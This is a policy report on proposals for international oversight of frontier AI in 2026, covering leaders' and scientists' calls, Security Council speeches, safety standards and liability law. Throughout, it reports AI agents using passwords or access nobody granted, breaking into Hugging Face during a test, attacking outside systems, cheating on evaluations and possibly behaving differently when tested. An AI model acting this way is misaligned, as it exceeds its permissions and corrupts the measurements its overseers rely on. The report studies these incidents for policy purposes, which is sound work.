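2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
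3. UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed.

The call binds nobody, including the leaders who signed it, although some newspapers described its measures as binding. The word "mandatory" appears only in a request to companies. The signatories have not created an agency, specified the thresholds or established a testing regime (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). They don't ask for a slowdown either, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed such calls but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, in *Statement*).

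The thresholds would need the most work. For example, states might agree to meet whenever a model could take over a simulated company network without human help. If the developer didn't have to report that result before release, the institution might not call the meeting until thousands of businesses were already using the model.

According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites. The text of the call mentions verification but not inspectors.

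The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the absentees at launch included the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Support has since grown. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an October commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr say more than 30 political leaders back a call for an international AI agency. They probably mean the Finnish and Norwegian call, although it only asks UN members to "explore" creating an institution. LaForge and Orr want middle powers such as India, Brazil, South Korea and the EU's members to prepare a joint safety agenda for a summit in Geneva in June 2027. These countries could share testing facilities and require testing and audits for access to their markets.

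Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a single set of global standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

About 400 scientists from 34 countries proposed a more specialised body on 13 October. It would set standards for containment, meaning measures that keep a model under test away from outside systems, and maintain a registry of significant security incidents that would eventually become public. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) says the scientists also want independent oversight and want frontier models to be initially "air-gapped", or cut off from external networks. They say developers of models capable of hacking should adopt strict containment immediately, without waiting for governments to finish negotiating.

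This proposal fits the Hugging Face case well because agents on a properly isolated network could not have reached the company. It would help less with the household assistant, which needs internet access to be useful. A Russian report on the letter, *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), says that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, is also discussing an international technology stability board.

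A new organisation could take several legal forms. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, compares four and favours one that governments run with the participation of experts and civil society.

### A compact on extreme risks

The Strategic Foresight Group, a research organisation in Mumbai, takes a narrower approach in a report launched in Geneva on 6 July 2026. It proposes a global compact on four risks where it believes governments already broadly agree: attacks on critical infrastructure, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that people cannot control. According to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report, Calls For Global Rules* (2026), the group's three main recommendations are that developers test advanced models for safety before release, report serious incidents within about 72 hours, and take additional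 precautions with models trained using more than a certain amount of computing power.

The group suggests a threshold of around 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations. South Korea, China and American lawmakers already use computing power to identify the most powerful models, and SB 53 uses the lower figure. A data centre performing 10²⁰ operations a second would pass the lower threshold in under 12 days and the upper one in almost four months, so a company could train several models that only the lower threshold would cover. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but measuring it does not show how a deployer's retraining has changed a model.

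The 72-hour deadline matches New York's. It would have helped Australia after the Medicare intrusion only if the report had to go to the Australian government.

### Using international law that already exists

Countries can have obligations to one another without a new treaty. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that the technology leaders' warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Harold Hongju Koh and other experts formed the Oxford Process, which has published several statements on how international law applies to cyber operations, each with more than 100 signatories. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports that the group also plans to address AI. Such statements are not binding, but experts can write them without the consent of the US or Chinese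 government.

International law already includes a duty to warn. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the damage and deaths caused when two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned the ships.

A lawyer could argue that a government owes a similar warning if it knows that AI agents on its territory are attacking another country's computers. Proving that the government knew would be difficult. If a developer never tells its government about an intrusion, that government has nothing to pass on. A country that requires few incident reports may therefore owe fewer warnings, which would give it a perverse incentive to keep its reporting laws weak.

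### What the executives told the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI. The speakers included Sam Altman, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Hugging Face chief executive Clément Delangue, and Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN scientific panel.

Amodei made the most specific proposals, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He said countries should be able to assess what frontier models can do and verify one another's commitments. He also wanted common standards for testing whether a model might escape human control or be misused, and a system for notifying countries of AI incidents that pose significant risks.

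That notification system is the closest of these proposals to the rule Australia needed. Its value would depend on how "significant" is defined. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters on the day of the meeting that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. Australia would consider that significant, but the company responsible might disagree if nobody had been harmed.

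Altman spoke more generally, and press accounts of his speech contain no list of tests or institutions like Amodei's. He warned that AI could develop too fast for people to understand or intervene, and said that beating competitors was no excuse for rash decisions. He also said that publicly accountable governments should shape the most important choices. Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. But he considered the unequal distribution of powerful AI a bigger risk than the technology itself, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

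The governments were divided. France wanted an international framework, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported cross-border cooperation and better emergency response. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulatory scheme and said countries should share best practices and build expertise at home. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and any dialogue to be between governments and proceed by consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

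The executives made their next major appeals on 30 November. Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments and outside evaluators inside AI companies, and to let the government halt a model too powerful to contain easily. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train successors. These are proposals for American law, although a waiting period would limit development. Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman argued the same day for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

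### What each proposal would require

The table leaves out the UN panel and dialogue, which cannot impose requirements. A dash means the measure appears in neither the proposal's available text nor press accounts of it.

| Proposal | Testing before release | Independent audit | Incident sharing | Warning to affected countries | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Yes, voluntary | Independent testing, voluntary | Companies should work towards it | — | Only in general terms |
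| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes, voluntary | Outside evaluation as appropriate | Companies should work towards sharing information | — | Yes, at a limit the company sets |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Where appropriate | — | States exchange information about significant effects | — | States consider banning certain uses |
| AI Red Lines, 2025 | — | — | — | — | Bans that governments would choose |
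| Strategic Foresight Group, July 2026 | Yes | — | Within about 72 hours | — | — |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for serious incidents | Not directly; states meet when a model crosses a threshold | — |
| Amodei at the Security Council, September 2026 | Common testing standards | States verify capabilities and commitments | Yes | Yes, for significant risks | Ban on AI for biological weapons |
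| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Rules for containing models under test | Independent oversight | International registry | — | Isolation of models at first |

Sharing information about an incident differs from warning the affected country, which may need to act the same day. The leaders' call could cover both if its signatories added a rule on who must contact that country's government and how quickly.

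### Whether rules would be premature

Kratsios told the Security Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." Some evidence supports his view. AISI found that Astra attacked outside software in a simulation in which the older GPT-5.5 had not, so a treaty that fixed its list of required tests in 2025 might have missed a danger that appeared in 2026. The Infobae article gives another reason for caution. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty protecting the ozone layer, worked because scientists agreed, the damage was visible and substitutes for the harmful chemicals were available, but AI has no equivalent substitute.

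Proponents can reply that governments come to understand the technology through testing and incident reports. This is a good argument for requiring reports, which would be useful even if experts disagreed about the eventual danger. It is a weaker argument for writing detailed tests into a treaty, because an institution should be able to revise the tests without renegotiating the treaty.

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign the scientists' letter, attributes the recent break-ins to engineering failures and sees no evidence in them of a threat to humanity, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*. He may be right about the cause, but the letter's containment rules would still be useful, because engineers often deal with such failures by agreeing on standards.

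Other critics think the necessary laws already exist. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, says the AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objects that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he calls for governments to enforce European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Enforcement would be quicker than a treaty, and governments could do both. But European law may not help a victim in Australia, and prosecution after a break-in doesn't provide early warning.

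### Whether rules would protect the largest companies

Ohemeng-Boamah acknowledges the suspicion that leading companies want rules that would entrench their dominance. Fixed costs make this plausible, since a $5 million audit would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million model and 50% to that of a $10 million model. Strict rules could also discourage developers from publishing their models' weights. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American ones were more restricted.

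A computing threshold would spare most small developers the cost of an audit, though it would not help the smaller companies just above it. Another safeguard is to keep the largest companies from writing the rules alone. Under the White House Accord, the six signatories are to meet regularly to set standards. The Center for AI Safety notes that a lawsuit filed in autumn 2026 accuses four of them of breaching antitrust law by agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. This is only an allegation, but it shows why public authorities and independent experts need to take part. Ohemeng-Boamah argues that the concern about dominance deserves serious consideration but does not justify having no rules.

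### Whether poorer countries would have a say

Most African countries use frontier models without building any, yet they may suffer a large share of the fraud and cyberattacks involving these models. If the countries with the leading developers write the safety tests, the tests may miss the risks that matter most in Africa. For example, a bookkeeping model that handles American bank logins safely might fail on the mobile payments that a shop in Kenya relies on.

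Many governments also lack the staff and laws to apply a common standard. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council in September 2025 that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary regulations, and Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Developed and developing countries also have very different ideas of what makes AI dangerous, according to Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, interviewed in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*.

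Ohemeng-Boamah considers this a reason for a strong UN role. He wants independent evaluators with real access, a formal voice for countries without frontier developers, and money to train regulators. Kenya and South Africa signed the leaders' call, which includes a promise of access to expertise and evaluation for every region but no budget to provide it.

### Whether standards would cost a country its lead

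Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and that the United States would keep its lead over China, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Browne (2026) predicted in August, in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, that Beijing would treat an agreement to restrain powerful models as an attempt to contain China.

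Bengio disputed the assumption behind these positions. He told the Council that the race results from choices, including the companies' own, and "is not a law of nature," Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports. Ohemeng-Boamah argues that mistrust strengthens the case for standards that each side can verify. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts would model such a deal on nuclear arms control.

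Suppose American developers lead Chinese ones by six months, and a new standard adds six weeks of testing to each model. If verification ensures that both countries comply, the lead is still six months. If only the Americans comply, it shrinks to about four and a half. Amodei described a six-week delay at Anthropic as "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The objection that testing would reduce the American lead is therefore much weaker against rules that both countries follow than against restraint by one.

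This objection is weaker still against incident warnings, which hardly slow development. The United States and China have accepted such warnings in principle. At their summit on 24 September, they agreed to set up a hotline for AI accidents and emergencies. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, thinks this may be the minimum on which countries can agree. The hotline is bilateral, so it would not cover Australia.

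## How a technical safety standard for frontier AI is written

The governments, companies and scientists behind the 2026 proposals want common tests for frontier models, but none of the proposals contains a test that a laboratory could run. Committees of experts usually write such tests, and an international standard typically takes them about three years. Governments have quicker ways to produce guidance on frontier AI, but that guidance is less exact and carries less authority.

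### From draft to use

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards in a joint committee. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and ANSI in the United States, and each has one vote. Most of the experts who draft the standards come from companies, universities and government agencies.

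Suppose the committee takes on the problem from the bookkeeping example, in which a model that gets stuck uses a password nobody gave it. The committee first has to set the standard's scope, and "general-purpose models that operate other software" might work. A standard for bookkeeping software would not cover the household assistant that turned off the boiler, while "AI safety" is too broad a subject for the committee to finish.

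The experts then define the hazard. The definition "using access that nobody granted" is ambiguous when, for example, a user has left a password in a shared folder. If one laboratory counts that as permission and another doesn't, they will report different break-in rates for identical behaviour.

The test method could require running 1,000 office tasks, each with a missing permission, on the version of the model that customers will get, with its usual safeguards on. The pass criterion is a limit on break-ins, say one per 1,000 blocked tasks. To be 95% confident that a model meets this limit, the laboratory would need about 3,000 runs with no break-ins. A clean result in 1,000 runs would not be enough, because a model with three times the allowed rate would still have about a 5% chance of producing it. Many standards describe only the method and leave the limit to a regulator or a buyer.

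After several rounds of comments, the national bodies vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve it, not counting abstentions, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If 36 bodies vote, ten can block it. ISO uses "consensus" to mean that no important group maintains its opposition on a substantial point, which does not require unanimity.

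Once ISO publishes the standard, conformity assessment can begin. A developer might test its own model, hire a laboratory or apply to an independent body for a certificate, which should cover only the version tested. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years to decide whether to revise them. That is slow for frontier AI. OpenAI, for example, moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra between September and early December 2026.

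### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its AI work. It contains no test of a model. Managers must adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit the results and correct any problems. An independent auditor checks the organisation's records and practices, and ISO does not issue certificates. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

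The developer of the bookkeeping model could pass such an audit and still sell the model. It tested the model, recorded the 20 break-ins, had a manager accept the risk, and set a date to review it. The auditor would check that the company had followed its own process. The standard sets no maximum rate of break-ins, so a company whose model breaks in at ten times the rate could hold the same certificate.

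The process is still useful, because a company without one might never have run the test. But older management standards are a poor fit for models with so many uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that most standards for managing AI risk were written for narrow AI (systems that do one job), and that they are hard to replace because the science behind frontier AI is not yet settled.

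A safety framework can be well written without making a company's AI safe. METR (2025) published a sample framework, drawn mainly from the EU's code of practice, that companies can copy and fill in. METR warned that it did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels.

### Europe's late standards and the code that filled the gap

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, write standards that can have legal effect in the EU. If the European Commission requests a standard and then lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. The AI Act relies on these "harmonised standards" to turn phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy" into requirements an engineer can check.

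In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee missed the deadline of 30 April 2025, partly because it could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001. That standard lets an organisation manage risk in light of its own objectives, whereas the AI Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure. They let drafts that passed the public enquiry skip the final vote, and assigned small groups to finish the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

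The Commission had asked for standards on high-risk systems such as hiring software, so even if the standards had been on time, they would have left out most of what concerns frontier models. For general-purpose models, the AI Act provided for a code of practice instead. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment. Work began on 30 September 2024, and the code went through three public drafts. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties it explained took effect.

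The code has a weaker legal status than a harmonised standard because following it does not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission and the member states judged it adequate in August 2025, so developers can rely on it to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A developer that refuses to sign must show compliance in some other way.

The code also lets companies set the important limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the code with developers' own frameworks and shows that signatories must look for risks in two ways. They follow a structured process to find risks particular to their model, and they examine four risks named in the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory then defines its own risk tiers and decides which are acceptable.

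### The British and American institutes

Britain is trying to develop good practice first and turn it into formal standards later. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, sets out the practices and controls that the institute considers most urgent. It argues that rapid progress has outpaced several existing practices, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the plan as addressing gaps in how models are trained and evaluated. The institute wants to work these practices out with developers and is not seeking to make them mandatory.

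This order has a practical advantage, since engineers can try a practice for a few months and drop it if it fails, whereas a bad clause in a published standard may survive for years. The institute also has some of the tools, including a playbook it released in June with open-source code and a five-layer design that other evaluators can copy. A month later, an international network of institutes completed its first guidance on good evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's ten members include the EU, Japan, Kenya, Britain and the United States, but not China.

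However, the British institute depends on companies' cooperation because it has no legal power to make them share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The US government can also interfere with its access. In September, reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Britain's AI minister later confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

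The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). Its current name reflects a 2026 executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

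According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI helps industry develop voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It is not a regulator, and part of its job is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and ensure US dominance of international standards. Those last two tasks could make other countries doubt its neutrality, even if its tests are excellent.

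In October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the steps include watching for unexpected activity, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government. The practices build on a workshop held about five months earlier, in May. They cover how a developer should respond after an escape but set no limit on how often a model may attempt one.

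### Why two companies' danger levels do not match

Developers already grade their models' dangers. The twelve company policies that METR compares in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* share the idea of a capability threshold, the point at which an ability could cause severe harm without new safeguards. The companies draw these thresholds in different places, however, and sometimes use the same word for different things. OpenAI and Meta both had levels called "high" and "critical" in their 2025 frameworks:

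| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | The model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | The model would help significantly with a catastrophic attack but would not be enough to carry one out |
| Consequence | Release is possible with sufficient safeguards | No release until safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate" |
| "Critical" | The model could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | The model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, and safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough |
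| Consequence | Safeguards are also necessary during development | Development stops |

Suppose OpenAI and Meta build the same model, which gives significant help with a known biological weapon, and add equally good filters. OpenAI would label its model "high" because it rates what the model can do, while Meta would label its model "moderate" because it rates the risk that remains after the filters. A deployer comparing the two labels would wrongly conclude that Meta's model was safer.

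The companies also track different risks. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its 2025 document, also covers biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but its third category is loss of control. A self-improving model might also be hard to control, but a company's model could reach either threshold without reaching the other.

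### A common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US paper from November 2026, proposes replacing the companies' labels with levels that the government defines. It is unclear who issued the paper, because the copy on the Washington Sun's website opens without naming anyone. The paper argues that the federal government should take on the problem, so it is best read as a proposal, not federal policy.

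Under this proposal, NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

The paper borrows from two existing systems. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into categories by how far away an accident could do harm, which depends largely on the amount of radioactive material on site. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, with stricter precautions for laboratories that handle more dangerous germs. A common scale for AI would at least mean that two models at level 3 needed the same protection, whoever made them.

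No measure of a model's ability to attack a computer network is comparable to the amount of plutonium at a nuclear site, for which two competent inspectors should get nearly the same figure. The agencies could publish definitions in six months, but a reliable way of assigning models to the levels would probably take longer.

### One model, three scores

METR's June 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how widely measurements of the same model can vary. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

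Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring software. The figure is lowest when cheating counts as failure and highest when it counts as success. If a standard required extra safeguards above 40 hours, or one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under two of the three scoring rules.

The figures differ so much because METR fits a curve to the model's results and finds where it crosses 50%, and that curve can be fairly flat for long tasks. Suppose a model's success rate falls by five percentage points each time the tasks double in length. If it completes 47.5% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is about 11 hours. If counting cheated runs as successes raises that rate to 70%, the horizon becomes 256 hours. A change of 22.5 points in the success rate therefore multiplies the horizon by more than 20. Estimates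 that long are also well above the length of most of METR's tasks, so they deserve much less confidence than the lowest estimate.

There is no obviously right way to score test runs in which the model cheats. Counting them as failures shows how well the model does its job, but may hide an ability to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits tricks that may not work outside the test. Leaving those runs out hides behaviour that is itself dangerous, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A standard could require all three scores and a separate count of cheating.

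Britain's AI Security Institute has had the same problem as METR. In July 2026, its *Updates on AISI's work* reported cheating in every one of its tests of hacking ability. The institute also found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changed both the agent's measured ability and how fast the best models appeared to be improving.

### What two laboratories would have to agree on

For two laboratories to get the same answer about the bookkeeping model, the standard would have to fix at least these details:

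| Detail | What the standard would specify |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, its settings and its written instructions |
| Safeguards | Which filters and monitors are on |
| Surroundings | The software, passwords and internet access available to the model |
| Budget | Time and computing power per attempt, and the number of attempts |
| Tasks | A common pool that the developer has not seen |
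| Scoring | What counts as a break-in, a cheat or an unfinished run, and who decides |
| Statistics | The number of runs and how to report uncertainty |

The written instructions given to a model can alone decide the result of a test. In AISI's simulation, adding one sentence about scope prevented most of Astra's attacks on outside targets. Two honest laboratories would have reached opposite conclusions about the same model if only one had included that sentence.

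If the committee publishes the test tasks, developers can train their models to pass them, but if it keeps the tasks secret, outsiders can't check whether they are fair. The committee could publish the method and some examples in the standard, while approved laboratories share a confidential pool of tasks. NIST started a similar programme in July 2026 that tests models on data withheld from their developers.

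Laboratories would still sometimes disagree by chance. If a model's true break-in rate is 2%, a laboratory that runs 1,000 tasks will usually see between 11 and 29 break-ins. With a limit of 20, two laboratories following identical procedures would disagree about half the time on whether the model passes. The standard could require more runs whenever a result is close to the limit. The extra runs would cost money, but the requirement is easy to specify.

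No procedure can fully correct for a model that behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, acknowledges in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that the science of measuring AI safety is still relatively immature. A strict pass mark adopted today might therefore set a precise threshold for the wrong property.

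### Speed against consensus

OpenAI wants governments to act before the science is complete. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) proposes "establishing consensus safeguards today" and strengthening them as models improve. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, already revises its guidance quickly, with a new edition each year since 2024. The latest, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), has appendices on grading risks and on managing the risks of AI agents. As a framework, it needs less precision than a formal test standard.

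The faster documents took less time partly because fewer people could block them. That is less of a problem for advice on responding to an escaped agent, which a company can ignore if it proves wrong, than for a pass mark that keeps a model off the market. Consensus also gives other countries a reason to use the result. China, for example, is unlikely to adopt levels written by American defence agencies, however good they are.

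Several groups now want to write the standards. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes a "cacophony" in which Japan leads a G7 project, Sam Altman wants a US-led forum, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports an American standards body. Britain and Canada are trying to reduce the confusion by working on standards compatible enough for each to recognise the other's security practices, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

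A sensible compromise would be to divide the document between two bodies. The scope, hazard definition and reporting format change slowly, so a formal committee could agree on them. The tasks and computing budgets need revision every few months, so a smaller technical group could update them under published rules. The institutes' network could do this work, but it would have to find a way to involve Chinese laboratories.

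### Expertise against capture

Developers know things about their models that a standards committee could not find out without their help, such as which safeguards slow a product down and which tests the models have learned to recognise. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* is useful because it provides some of this knowledge. It describes how the industry tests for dangerous abilities, though only as a "snapshot" of current practice. The risk is that a committee copies the snapshot into a standard, which would then require companies to do only what they already do.

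Companies also have more people to send to standards committees. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members of the CEN and CENELEC committee on AI represented companies or consultancies. This does not prove that these members weakened the drafts, and some small firms on the committee may want strict rules for their large suppliers. But drafting takes years of unpaid meetings, and consumer groups and poorer countries can rarely afford to send experts. Public funding for those experts would help.

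Public institutes are a partial remedy. The British institute published the worrying Astra results, even though its dependence on developers' goodwill might tempt it to soften its findings. It would be in a stronger position if it did not need the companies' consent for access.

The case for relying on industry is also much stronger for writing a standard's test method than for setting its limit. A developer's engineers may know best how to count break-ins accurately, but they have no special knowledge of how many a shop's supplier should have to tolerate, and their employer profits from a higher limit. Companies could therefore help write the test method, while a public authority that hears from the people at risk sets the limit.

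## How safety standards change liability for missing warnings

Suppose a committee had published a limit of one break-in per 1,000 blocked tasks before the household assistant went on sale. The model behind the assistant broke in 20 times in its developer's test, so it would have failed badly. The family with the burst pipe would want to cite the standard in court. How much it helped them would depend mainly on whether it was voluntary or required by law.

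### Voluntary standards as evidence

Failing to meet a voluntary standard does not by itself make a developer liable, but the standard can help a claimant prove her case by showing that experts knew about the hazard and that the developer should have known too. If the standard covered every model that operates other software, the developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a link between office passwords and a boiler.

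A developer whose model met the limit would also cite the standard to argue that it had been as careful as its industry expects. American courts consider this argument but can reject it. The leading case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also concerned missed warnings. In March 1928, a storm off New Jersey sank two coal barges. The tugs towing them had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed the weather reports that led other captains to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

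A developer that followed every common industry practice could lose for the same reason if it left out a cheap safeguard, such as a rule blocking passwords that the family had not approved. The family would need evidence that the safeguard worked at the time. That is harder to show for AI than for radios, which shops already sold in 1928.

### Safety rules as a minimum

Under Section 4 of the Third Restatement, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. A product that complies can still be defective, although the jury may consider its compliance. This makes sense because officials usually set a minimum, and a manufacturer may learn of a danger they never considered. An ISO standard falls under Section 4 only if a law makes it compulsory.

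The rule must also address the risk at issue in the case. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but legislators wrote it to prevent catastrophes, so the family would struggle to use a breach of the developer's framework to prove that the assistant was defective.

The EU's new product liability directive has a similar rule. A court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage she suffered. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Breaching the EU's code of practice would not trigger the presumption, because the code is voluntary. Article 55 of the AI Act is mandatory, but it concerns large-scale risks, so a court might not accept that it was intended to protect against damage from a burst pipe.

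The presumption could be most useful when the law requires the warning. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions that describe foreseeable dangers to health and safety. Suppose software that sorts emergency calls misses heart attacks in a way its provider could have foreseen, and the instructions do not mention this. Once Article 13 applies, an injured patient could argue that the omission is enough to presume a defect. The household assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so the family would have to prove the defect in another way.

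Complying with EU safety rules gives a manufacturer a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect, for example if a law had required an AI assistant to use any password it found.

### What SB 813 gives a developer

A safe harbour would give a developer more protection than evidence of compliance does. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, originally contained a limited safe harbour. According to the draft summaries reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have had private bodies chosen by the attorney general certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care.

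The claimant could have rebutted that presumption, and the 20 break-ins would have been good evidence against it. The presumption concerned only reasonable care, so it appears not to have affected strict liability.

Legislators removed the presumption from SB 813 before passing it. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI, so the law provides no safe harbour. Audits are voluntary, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. Courts could probably have considered such audits anyway, so the clause on audits may change very little.

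The clause may even help claimants, because it covers the fact that an audit took place, whatever the result. If an auditor had reported the password habit and the developer had released the model unchanged, the family would have more reason than the developer to show the audit to the jury.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Senator McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary, flexible framework. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". Developers may pay these organisations market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The organisations must send the state annual reports on their methods and independence, but need not include their findings on particular models. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

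One argument for restoring the presumption is that developers have less reason to invite an audit if it gives claimants evidence and they get nothing in return. But the presumption would have put the burden of proof on injured people, who have the least information, and certifiers paid by developers might have been lenient. Dropping it makes sense while the tests behind any certificate remain so unreliable.

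Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in Congress in June 2025, would shield AI developers from some lawsuits over mistakes by doctors and other professionals who use their models, if the developers published information about the models' design and limits. This would reward developers for warning doctors well. However, a patient harmed by a doctor's mistake might lose a claim against the developer because of a document she had never seen.

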